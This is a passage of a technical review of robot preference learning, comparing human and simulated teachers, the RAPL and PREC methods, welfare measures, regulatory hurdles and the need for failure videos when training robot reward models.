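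The preferences were also simple. Each can be stated in a sentence, most people would share it, and camera images usually show whether the robot respected it. The person in these trials was therefore much like a simulated user, with one fixed rule that they could apply to any video. The trials show that RAPL can work with camera images, a real arm and human rankings. They provide little evidence about how it would work with a user who is torn between speed and care, or who can't explain what bothers them about a video.

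### People and programs as teachers

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers in 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, people answered 700 comparisons per task, and a program answered 350, 700 or 1,400 using the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. Half the efficiency means twice as many answers are needed, which by the formula for random reversals would require about 15% of answers to be wrong.

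On one task, which involved a four-legged walking robot called Ant, feedback from people worked significantly better than feedback from the program. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this helped the robot learn. The instruction therefore contributed at least as much to the advantage as human judgement did.

These comparisons are based on little data. Each human result comes from one training run, while the program's results are averages of five runs. One of the researchers, not an outside rater, answered the questions for two of the eight tasks. On another task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

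The study also included seven Atari games, where people answered 5,500 comparisons. On most games, their answers were as useful as the program's or slightly less so, and often trained the player about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven timing as reasons for the gap. In Qbert, the player trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the player learned more from this than from the game's own score.

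Simulated users are better than people in some ways and worse in others. They avoid some mistakes that people make, but those that score behavior with a crude formula ignore partial progress that a person would reward.

### When people reject the true reward

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rough reward and uses preferences only to learn a correction to it. In one test, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. With 400 answers, given in batches of 20, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than it did with PEBBLE.

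The volunteers saw each clip's total true reward on screen, to help with close calls. Even so, in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they explain that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The result is striking because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people the total reward makes their preferences follow it more closely.

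The formula for this task suggests one way the reward could differ from people's judgments. The reward depends on how far the window has opened and how close the gripper is to the handle, and a low value for either lowers the total. Suppose the window is fully open and the robot moves its gripper away until the closeness term falls from 1 to one half. The reward per step drops from 10 to 5, although few people would mind. *VLP* also casts doubt on the official reward for three tasks, including this one.

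A researcher who scored the volunteers against the true reward would have counted their choices as errors. The human labels for the pen-turning task contradicted the simulator's reward more than half the time, and it is similarly unclear whether those contradictions were errors. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the robot on whether the window opened. But they used the window task only with human teachers, so the study can't show whether a program would have taught the robot better or worse.

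Training people to judge behaviour the way a learning algorithm assumes they do has had mixed results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that an algorithm that assumes people judge by regret produced near-optimal behaviour more often when people had been trained to judge that way than when they were untrained. But when people were trained to judge by summed reward, as most simulated users do, an algorithm that assumes summed reward gave comparatively poor results. Training people to imitate the usual simulated user therefore isn't an obvious solution.

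### Studies with several people

Larger groups of people have mostly graded robots rather than taught them. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowd workers, who watched pairs of simulated robots attempt the same task. The robots' policies work from camera images and came from six projects. Workers first had to judge at least 8 out of 10 easy pairs correctly, and they were not told which policy controlled which robot.

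The workers also had to explain each choice in writing. Jangir and colleagues report that this made the answers more accurate, though they give no figures. If the effect holds for robot training, asking for written reasons would be a simple improvement, and the reasons could also be used in methods like the one by Hwang and colleagues, which so far has used reasons written by a program.

A model that scored the robots' progress ranked the six policies in the same order as the workers did. This agreement is between averages over thousands of comparisons, in which individual disagreements cancel out, so it doesn't show that a program can replace people. The similarly named *RoboArena* (2025) looked at single comparisons on real robots. Its evaluators scored each attempt for partial success and also said which of two policies they preferred. In 11% of cases, the scores and the preference didn't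 match. Sometimes both attempts had earned the same score but the evaluator liked one better, for instance because it moved more decisively. A simulated user that looked only at progress would get these cases wrong or miss the preference. The share of such cases would presumably be higher for tasks chosen because it matters how the robot does them.

*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) is a good example of how to grade a real robot from video. Six raters compared two policies in 20 scenes for each of two tasks, pushing and pouring. They didn't know which policy was which, and the videos appeared in random left-right order. All six preferred the new policy in most scenes. If each rater had been equally likely to favour either policy, all six would have agreed only 3% of the time.

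The raters agreed only moderately about individual scenes. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring. If all the raters wanted the same thing, made random mistakes at a rate $e$ and chose each policy about equally often, kappa would equal $(1-2e)^2$, and these values would correspond to error rates of roughly 16% and 20%. The error rates are only rough because the raters clearly favoured one policy, but they are a reason not to rely on one person's grades.

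*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compared two ways of collecting robot demonstrations with similar care. Ten people judged clips from 11 tasks without knowing which method had produced them. At least six people saw each clip, and nobody saw the same one twice. They answered on a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 for no preference, so people without a preference did not have to choose arbitrarily. The new method won 70% of all comparisons and 80% of those without a tie, so about 13% were ties.

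Neither of these two studies concerned a personal preference or used the raters' judgements to teach the robot. The freeform method of Torne and colleagues comes closer, since it used people's judgements to train a real arm with two cameras on four tasks. In the cloth-folding study, *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, the researchers chose three folding styles for each type of garment in advance and gave the robot points for each correct step. This makes the scoring objective, but it tests whether a robot can adopt an assigned style, not whether people who fold shirts their own way would be satisfied.

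*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) points out that most preference-learning studies treat all labels as if they came from one kind of person. Studies that include several users typically merge their answers into a single policy. Ignoring differences between users can by itself make results look poor, which Zhou and Biyik suspect happened in their study with crowd workers.

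Evidence from outside robotics is encouraging. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method that asks a few questions and then picks the text or image that suits the user best. The researchers first used simulated users and then recruited 960 people, 80 for each combination of method, subject and condition. Half the people played a character whose tastes they had read about, and the other half followed their own. The improvements seen with simulated users carried over to real people. But each session took only seven and a half minutes and cost $1.80, with the options prepared in advance. Sessions with a robot would probably take longer and cost more, because the robot has to carry out each option and someone has to tidy up afterwards.

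### What an adequate study would need

A study first needs enough users, because one person's results can't show how much a method's success depends on the person. If twelve people each teach a robot and all twelve robots improve, the method could still fail for up to 22% of users in general. With 30 successes out of 30, that limit falls to about 10%. The robot-teaching studies by Merker and colleagues and in *CIVIL* used groups of 10 to 12 people, which is enough to detect a typical benefit but not to rule out that the method fails for a sizeable minority.

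The number of trials needed depends on how far apart the policies' scores are. Fifteen trials per policy are plenty to distinguish a score of 0.2 from one of 0.8. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.5 from 0.7, as in RAPL's fork task, researchers would need about 90 trials per policy, and for 0.7 and 0.8 they would need about 290. Testing every policy on the same arrangements would reduce these numbers. Each user should also train the robot more than once, with fresh rankings each time, because otherwise researchers can't tell a good method from a lucky set of 20 rankings.

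Researchers should ask each person some questions twice, well apart and with the videos in a different order. This helps to separate careless answers from different tastes. If each person errs independently on 10% of pairs, they will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, and two people with the same preferences will also disagree on 18%. If two people disagree on 30%, their preferences must differ on about a fifth of the pairs. Repetition won't expose a consistent mistake, such as always overlooking the grip, but showing the same video from a better angle might. Repeating some questions weeks later would show whether the user's standards had changed.

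RAPL's tests varied the positions of the robot and the objects. A reward can fit every ranking and still depend on the background, so a stricter test would also use a bag, table and lighting that had not appeared in the ranked videos.

Grading is the hardest part to get right. People who didn't train the robot have no stake in the result, but they can't know what the user wanted. Users could write down their preferences before seeing any videos, and independent graders could then apply those written preferences. The users would also grade the videos, with the old and new policies mixed together and unlabelled. If the users gave higher ratings than the graders, either the written preferences were incomplete or the users' standards had shifted towards what the robot could do.

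It would also help to have people and a simulated user answer the same questions. RAPL's simulated grouping task is suitable because the videos are easy to produce and the true reward is known. Volunteers told to prefer objects pushed together could rank the same 150 triplets as the simulated user, and researchers could train one encoder on each set of rankings to measure how much ordinary human error worsens RAPL's results. A second group, told nothing about grouping, could rank the videos by their own taste to test whether anyone has the preference the simulated user was built to express.

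## What stands between these experiments and a robot on sale?

Even a good study with real users would test RAPL on only a few tasks, with researchers present. A company that sells robots has to satisfy strangers in homes it has never seen, and it remains responsible if the robot's behaviour changes later.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats crushed chips as a safety matter. It distinguishes what a robot could do from what the people affected think it should do, and its example of a sound plan with misaligned execution is a robot that picks up a bag of chips but crushes them. It also counts correct behaviour for the wrong reasons as misalignment, which would include a robot that picks the larger box only because the box is red.

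### What buyers can get

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots for the home. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO was due in American homes in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. At first it won't be able to work fully on its own, and human operators will control it remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensors and force control, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

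It is unclear whether 1X or any other maker trains its robots on customers' comparisons of videos. Remote operation could give a company a different kind of feedback. If an operator takes over just as the robot's fingers close on the middle of the bag, the takeover marks that moment as bad. But this feedback reflects the operator's judgement, and an operator who has never met the owner may not know that the owner wants the bag held by its edges.

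Touch sensors could also help with a weakness of RAPL, whose encoder receives only camera images. A force sensor could measure the grip even when the bag may be hiding the fingers from the camera. But a person ranking videos can't see the force, so the robot would learn from the rankings what a high force reading means only if the damage shows up somewhere in the video.

### Most of the labour is in the videos

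In their real-arm experiments, Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. At $25 an hour, an eight-hour day of someone's time costs $200, or two fifths of NEO's monthly fee, and covers one customer's preferences about one task. Thirty household tasks would take 30 days. RAPL used 20 rankings per task, which would cut this to three days if the time shrank in proportion. That doesn't include the 100 demonstrations per task that trained the starting policy.

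The time may not shrink in proportion, because it depends on how many videos the robot has to produce. In their 2026 position paper, Tian and colleagues call this the main burden of feedback in robotics. A company can run many copies of a language model at once, and people can read the output straight away. A robot's policy produces movements, which are hard to judge until a robot carries them out. Someone also has to put the objects back, match the starting positions and keep the robot from breaking anything.

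The number of rankings is a poor measure of the work involved. Twelve videos can form 220 triplets, and a person could rank every triplet by sorting the twelve videos from best to worst, which takes about 30 pairwise comparisons. A company could therefore report hundreds of rankings after very little filming, but they would cover only twelve attempts, so the company needs varied videos.

The company could film the robot's motions once and have every customer rank the same videos, so the robot wouldn't have to repeat the motions for each of thousands of customers. But the videos would show the company's test kitchen, and an encoder trained on them may not work with a different table or lighting. Simulation requires no robot time. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 arm paths by computer and drew the questions for their simulated experiments from these. Simulation is better suited to a preference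 about how close a mug passes to a laptop than to one about crushed chips.

### One policy for everyone, or one for each customer?

A single policy trained on every customer's answers tends to follow the majority. If seven customers in ten want speed and three want intact chips, the robot will probably squeeze the chips. Training a separate policy for each customer avoids this, but then each policy needs its own safety test. To show with 95% confidence that a policy does something dangerous in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without an incident. At a minute per attempt, that takes 50 hours. Testing five policies would take 250 hours, and testing one for each of 10,000 customers would take 57 years on one robot running continuously.

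*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* proposes a compromise called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). It sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one policy for each group. The company chooses the number of groups, $K$. Users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing videos.

PREC starts with an encoder that all users share. The researchers pool everyone's recordings and, without using the labels, train a network to predict how the robot's state will change in the next step. They then freeze this encoder, so a wrong label can't distort it. Like other fixed encoders, it may lose a detail that only a minority of users care about.

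Each group $k$ has a small network that turns the encoder's output into a reward. Averaging this reward over a clip $\tau$ gives a score $\hat{R}_k(\tau)$, and the model assumes that a member of the group calls the clip good with probability $1/(1+e^{-\hat{R}_k(\tau)})$. To find where user $i$ belongs, PREC multiplies the probabilities that group $k$'s reward gives to all of that user's labels $y_{im}$:

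$$L_{ik} = \prod_m P_k(y_{im} \mid \tau_{im}).$$

Suppose one group cares about grip and another about speed, and a user has labelled three clips. If every group starts with equal weight, the user joins the group with the highest product.

| Clip | User's label | Probability under "grip" | Probability under "speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, holds the edge | good | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| fast, squeezes the middle | bad | 0.8 | 0.2 |
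| fast, holds the edge | good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| product | | 0.648 | 0.054 |

The grip group's reward fits these labels 12 times as well, so the user joins that group. PREC then retrains each group's reward on its members' labels and reassigns the users. In the experiments, it does this for eight rounds. Finally, it trains one policy per group on the shared recordings, using that group's reward.

A group may briefly have very few members, and a reward trained on few labels would be unreliable. PREC therefore lets labels "leak" between groups. A user's labels count fully in their own group and with a weight of 0.05 in every other group. The paper proves that, with fixed group weights, a lower bound on how well the model fits the labels never falls from one round to the next. The procedure therefore converges, though not necessarily to the best grouping.

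The leak disadvantages people with unusual preferences. The experiments had 30 users. If one of them were alone in a group, the other 29 would contribute 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 users' worth of labels to it, compared with one user's worth from its only member. In a group of six, the other 24 users would contribute only a fifth as much as the members.

### How well did PREC work?

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 simulated users. A program gave each clip three scores between 0 and 1, such as stability, energy efficiency and regularity of gait. Each user weighted the three scores differently and labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The encoder received states and actions, not images.

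PREC was good at finding the groups, as measured by the silhouette score. This score is near 1 when users are close to their own group and far from the others, and negative when they are closer to another group. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the three true scores and PREC didn't.

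The researchers scored the behaviour of each user's policy with that user's own weighted score, and summarised the results in three ways. Utilitarian welfare is the average score across all users. Egalitarian welfare is the average across the worst-off 30%. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any user's score is close to zero.

In the chips example, suppose a fast policy is worth 0.9 to seven customers and 0.2 to the other three. Its utilitarian welfare is 0.69, its egalitarian welfare 0.20 and its Nash welfare 0.57. A policy worth 0.65 to all ten has slightly lower utilitarian welfare but higher egalitarian and Nash welfare.

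According to the text, PREC with three or five groups had the highest welfare on every measure and every robot when labels were error-free. According to the caption for the same results, its performance was only near-best in most cases. The alternatives included one pooled policy, separate policies for each user, and three earlier methods that the researchers adapted to the task.

The next table shows what the leak and the shared encoder contributed. Each cell gives the average score over all users, then over the worst-off 30%.

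| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.798 / 0.574 | 0.468 / 0.165 | 0.766 / 0.585 | 0.577 / 0.481 |
| No leak | 0.790 / 0.565 | 0.436 / 0.146 | 0.747 / 0.553 | 0.551 / 0.364 |
| No pretrained shared encoder | 0.784 / 0.545 | 0.417 / 0.141 | 0.643 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.425 |
| Neither | 0.786 / 0.555 | 0.413 / 0.132 | 0.680 / 0.564 | 0.482 / 0.188 |

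The full method is best everywhere, but on HalfCheetah and Hopper the leak slightly worsened results unless the pretrained encoder was also used. Small differences deserve some caution because the paper's figures for Ant without either part are inconsistent. It gives a Nash welfare of 0.421 and an average of 0.413, but Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which can't exceed the average.

More important for a product, the best method may still leave people dissatisfied. The users call a clip good only if it scores above 0.5. On Ant, the average user's score was below that, and the worst-off 30% averaged 0.165. Ant may just be a hard task to learn from recordings, but customers would still be unhappy with the result.

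PREC's advantage also depends on how much feedback each user gives. On Hopper, it clearly beat separate policies when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. At 500 labels each, separate policies had the highest average and Nash welfare. This makes sense, since one user with 500 labels provides as much feedback as a group of ten with 50 each, and the group's labels come from people who don't quite agree. Surprisingly, with few labels the single pooled policy was best or nearly best for the worst-off users. On Hopper, the usual complaint that a shared policy neglects minorities held only when there was enough feedback to learn what they wanted.

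The noise tests altered 16% or 28% of the labels, using the faults of B-Pref's scripted teachers, and PREC mostly kept its lead. Each label got one of five faults at random. At the lower noise setting, the wavering teacher gives even a perfect clip only a 62% chance of a "good" label, so about a fifth of all labels were close to coin tosses. The percentages overstate the difficulty, because wavering and random slips together reversed only 10–12% of labels at the lower setting and 13–14% at the higher one. Most of the other faults dropped a label, marked it undecided or judged the clip mainly by its end. Pooling the labels of similar users averages out random errors like these, but not errors the whole group shares, such as overlooking a squeeze.

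The experiments used simulated users, and the paper lists real preferences and physical robots as future work. All 30 users cared about the same three things and differed only in how much weight they gave each. Every user assigned to a group had provided labels that helped form the groups, but a company would mostly be assigning new customers. The example above suggests that assigning a new customer could be quick, because choosing among five existing policies takes far less information than learning a reward from scratch.

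### Does regulation rule out a policy for each user?

The paper supports its case for a small number of policies with an example from US law. Powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are Class II prescription devices, subject to special requirements that include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

In *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of these devices to verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards and run clinical tests under the proposed conditions of use, including representative obstacles and terrain. Makers must also notify the FDA before they market the device. The agency's product listing still puts powered exoskeletons in Class II.

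The order covers exoskeletons for people with paralysed or weakened limbs, not robots that tidy kitchens. It has no requirements specific to learned controllers or to controllers that differ between wearers, so the researchers drew their own conclusion that individual policies would be too burdensome. Their conclusion is reasonable, since clinical tests of one wearer's policy provide little evidence about another's.

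The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) weakens the argument somewhat by letting the maker of a device that uses AI submit a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each. An exoskeleton company might propose to adapt the controller to each wearer within stated limits. It would still have to explain how it will validate each adapted version, and the testing would remain expensive even if the paperwork became cheaper.

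### Customers who never see bad behaviour

A fifth of the recordings in PREC's experiments came from a robot moving at random. Nobody could let an exoskeleton move a patient that way. A responsible company would show its customers only acceptable behaviour, so it would collect no examples of behaviour they reject.

The robot also learns slowly from comparisons between acceptable videos. For the earlier user, each unit of squeezing lowers the reward by 3. When choosing between no squeeze and a squeeze of 0.1 units, this user picks the gentler grip only 57% of the time, so a robot would need roughly 350 answers to establish the preference reliably. If the squeeze is a full unit, the user picks the gentler grip 95% of the time, and fewer than ten answers would be enough.

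The position paper by Tian and colleagues makes the general case that good reward models need recordings of bad behaviour. Public robot datasets consist almost entirely of successes, because most robots learn by imitation and researchers filter the failures out. The three reward models that the paper tests get around this in different ways. ReWind learns from successful videos and from fake failures, which its designers make by shuffling or otherwise disturbing the successes. For a video of $T$ frames, training minimises

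$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(r_t - \tfrac{t}{T}\big)^2 + (r_t^-)^2\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for frame $t$ of the real video and $r_t^-$ the reward for the same frame of the fake failure. The target for a real video is simply the fraction of time that has passed. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a careful lift from a clumsy one, and a shuffled success looks nothing like a lid knocking into a bowl. GVL, the second model, asks GPT-5 to analyse the frames and then score them. Dopamine, the third, learns from labels of task progress.

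All three did badly on tasks where it matters how the task is done. To test whether examples of failure would help, the researchers gave GVL some from the same task before it scored a new video. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos of them raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where failures are easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt.

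Nobody had labelled those moments by hand. The researchers had GVL score each pair of videos ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. They then used the rejected video's scores as the example. This lets a company cheaply turn one human comparison into detailed feedback, although the details are only the model's estimates.

The gains are modest. On tool use, where the models had done little better than guessing, even ten more percentage points would leave more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. Every version of the test added videos of failures, so the results don't show whether extra videos of successes would have helped as much. Since those failures came from the task at hand, it is unclear whether a robot that has seen crushed chips would treat a carton of eggs more carefully.

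One of the four objections Tian and colleagues consider is that the internet data used to train models already includes plenty of accidents. They answer that such models haven't learned which robot behaviour people would penalise, and the failure of written descriptions supports this answer.

Another objection is that the real problem is what the models can observe, since they get no data on force, touch or sound. People judged these robots correctly from video alone, so the images contain the necessary information, but a model's encoder may not retain it. If the encoder discards information about the contact between lid and bowl, more failure videos won't help unless training also changes the encoder. The paper tested only examples given to an already trained model, so it doesn't rule out this version of the objection.

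Some would prefer a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. According to the paper, this too requires examples of failure, because measuring how often a model rates bad behaviour as good requires bad behaviour to test it on. The last objection is that engineers should write explicit rules, such as a limit on grip force, and check them automatically. Tian and colleagues accept that rules are useful but doubt that they can cover everything in an open world. In a product, rules and preferences would work well together, since a company could validate a few fixed limits once and let preferences decide everything within them.

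They call on companies with robot fleets to record and share the failures that already happen in routine operation, with safeguards for privacy, and on researchers to produce more failures in simulation. Customers could then rank videos of failures without a failure happening in their own homes. But if every bad video comes from a laboratory and every good one from the customer's kitchen, an encoder may learn to recognise laboratories rather than failures, so the company would need good and bad videos from both places.

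### When the home, the owner or the robot changes

The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens after a sale. It has 312 simulated tasks and 37 individual preferences. Besides preferences about motion and skill, it includes user profiles from which the robot must infer what to do. For example, given the profile "prefers to protect table surfaces", the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

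Robots without special training did worst on tasks with profiles, because a profile changes which object or place is correct. The best of the six models succeeded in 19% of these tasks. Li and colleagues then trained the strongest model, π0.5, on demonstrations that followed the preferences. The tests depend entirely on camera images and written instructions, but the robot learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

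They trained it in three ways. One version learned only from demonstrations with preferences, and a second learned from a mix of these and ordinary demonstrations. A third learned the ordinary tasks first and the preferences afterwards, much as a company might train a robot, sell it and then adapt it to its owner. The table gives each version's success rate on ordinary tasks, then how well it satisfied each kind of preference, all in percent. A failed task counts as zero satisfaction.

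| Training | Ordinary tasks | Motion | Skill | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | not tested | 85 | 77 | 85 |
| Mixed | 91 | 66 | 89 | 91 |
| Ordinary first, then preferences | 52 | 67 | 72 | 81 |
| Preferences only, in a new layout | not tested | 43 | 27 | 21 |

Adapting the robot afterwards badly damaged its ordinary skills. With ten chores a day, it would fail at nearly five. A company that had validated the robot before the sale would have to validate it again. Retraining on the original demonstrations together with the owner's would cut the failures to about one a day, but either the robot would need access to the original data or the owner's data would have to leave the house. This mixed training also weakened motion preferences. The researchers repeated the tests ten times but trained only one model of each kind, so another training run might give somewhat different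 numbers.

A new layout did even more harm, lowering overall satisfaction from 82% to 28%, mostly because the robot completed only 37% of the tasks. The successful runs still satisfied the preference fairly well, scoring about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a new home, then, the first problem would be getting the robot to complete its tasks.

With about 2,250 demonstrations, training on five layouts gave better results than training on two, at least on the layouts in the training set. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without any preference also helped, probably because they showed what the preference changed. Preference videos should likewise come from many kitchens.

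An owner may also add preferences over time, such as a gentle grip in March and less noise in June. After learning two preferences separately, the model followed both at once in 25% of trials. When it had learned a pair together and one of the two alone, it never satisfied the other alone. If an owner dropped one request, the robot might therefore stop following the other.

People in the same household may want different things from a robot. When two preferences conflicted, the robot finished the task 66% of the time, down from 73%, and satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though meeting either preference counted. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot did the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 trials, so the exact split means little, but the conflict often made the robot fail at both.

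PREC wouldn't resolve conflicting preferences within a household, because it assigns each person to a policy and the household shares one robot. The robot could switch policies if it recognised who gave the instruction, but the person who asks for chips may not be the one who eats them. When preferences conflict, the robot should often ask what to do, but LIBERO-PeRM doesn't test whether a robot asks when it should. It also leaves out preferences that change over time and those that people can't put into words, though comparing videos was meant to capture the latter.
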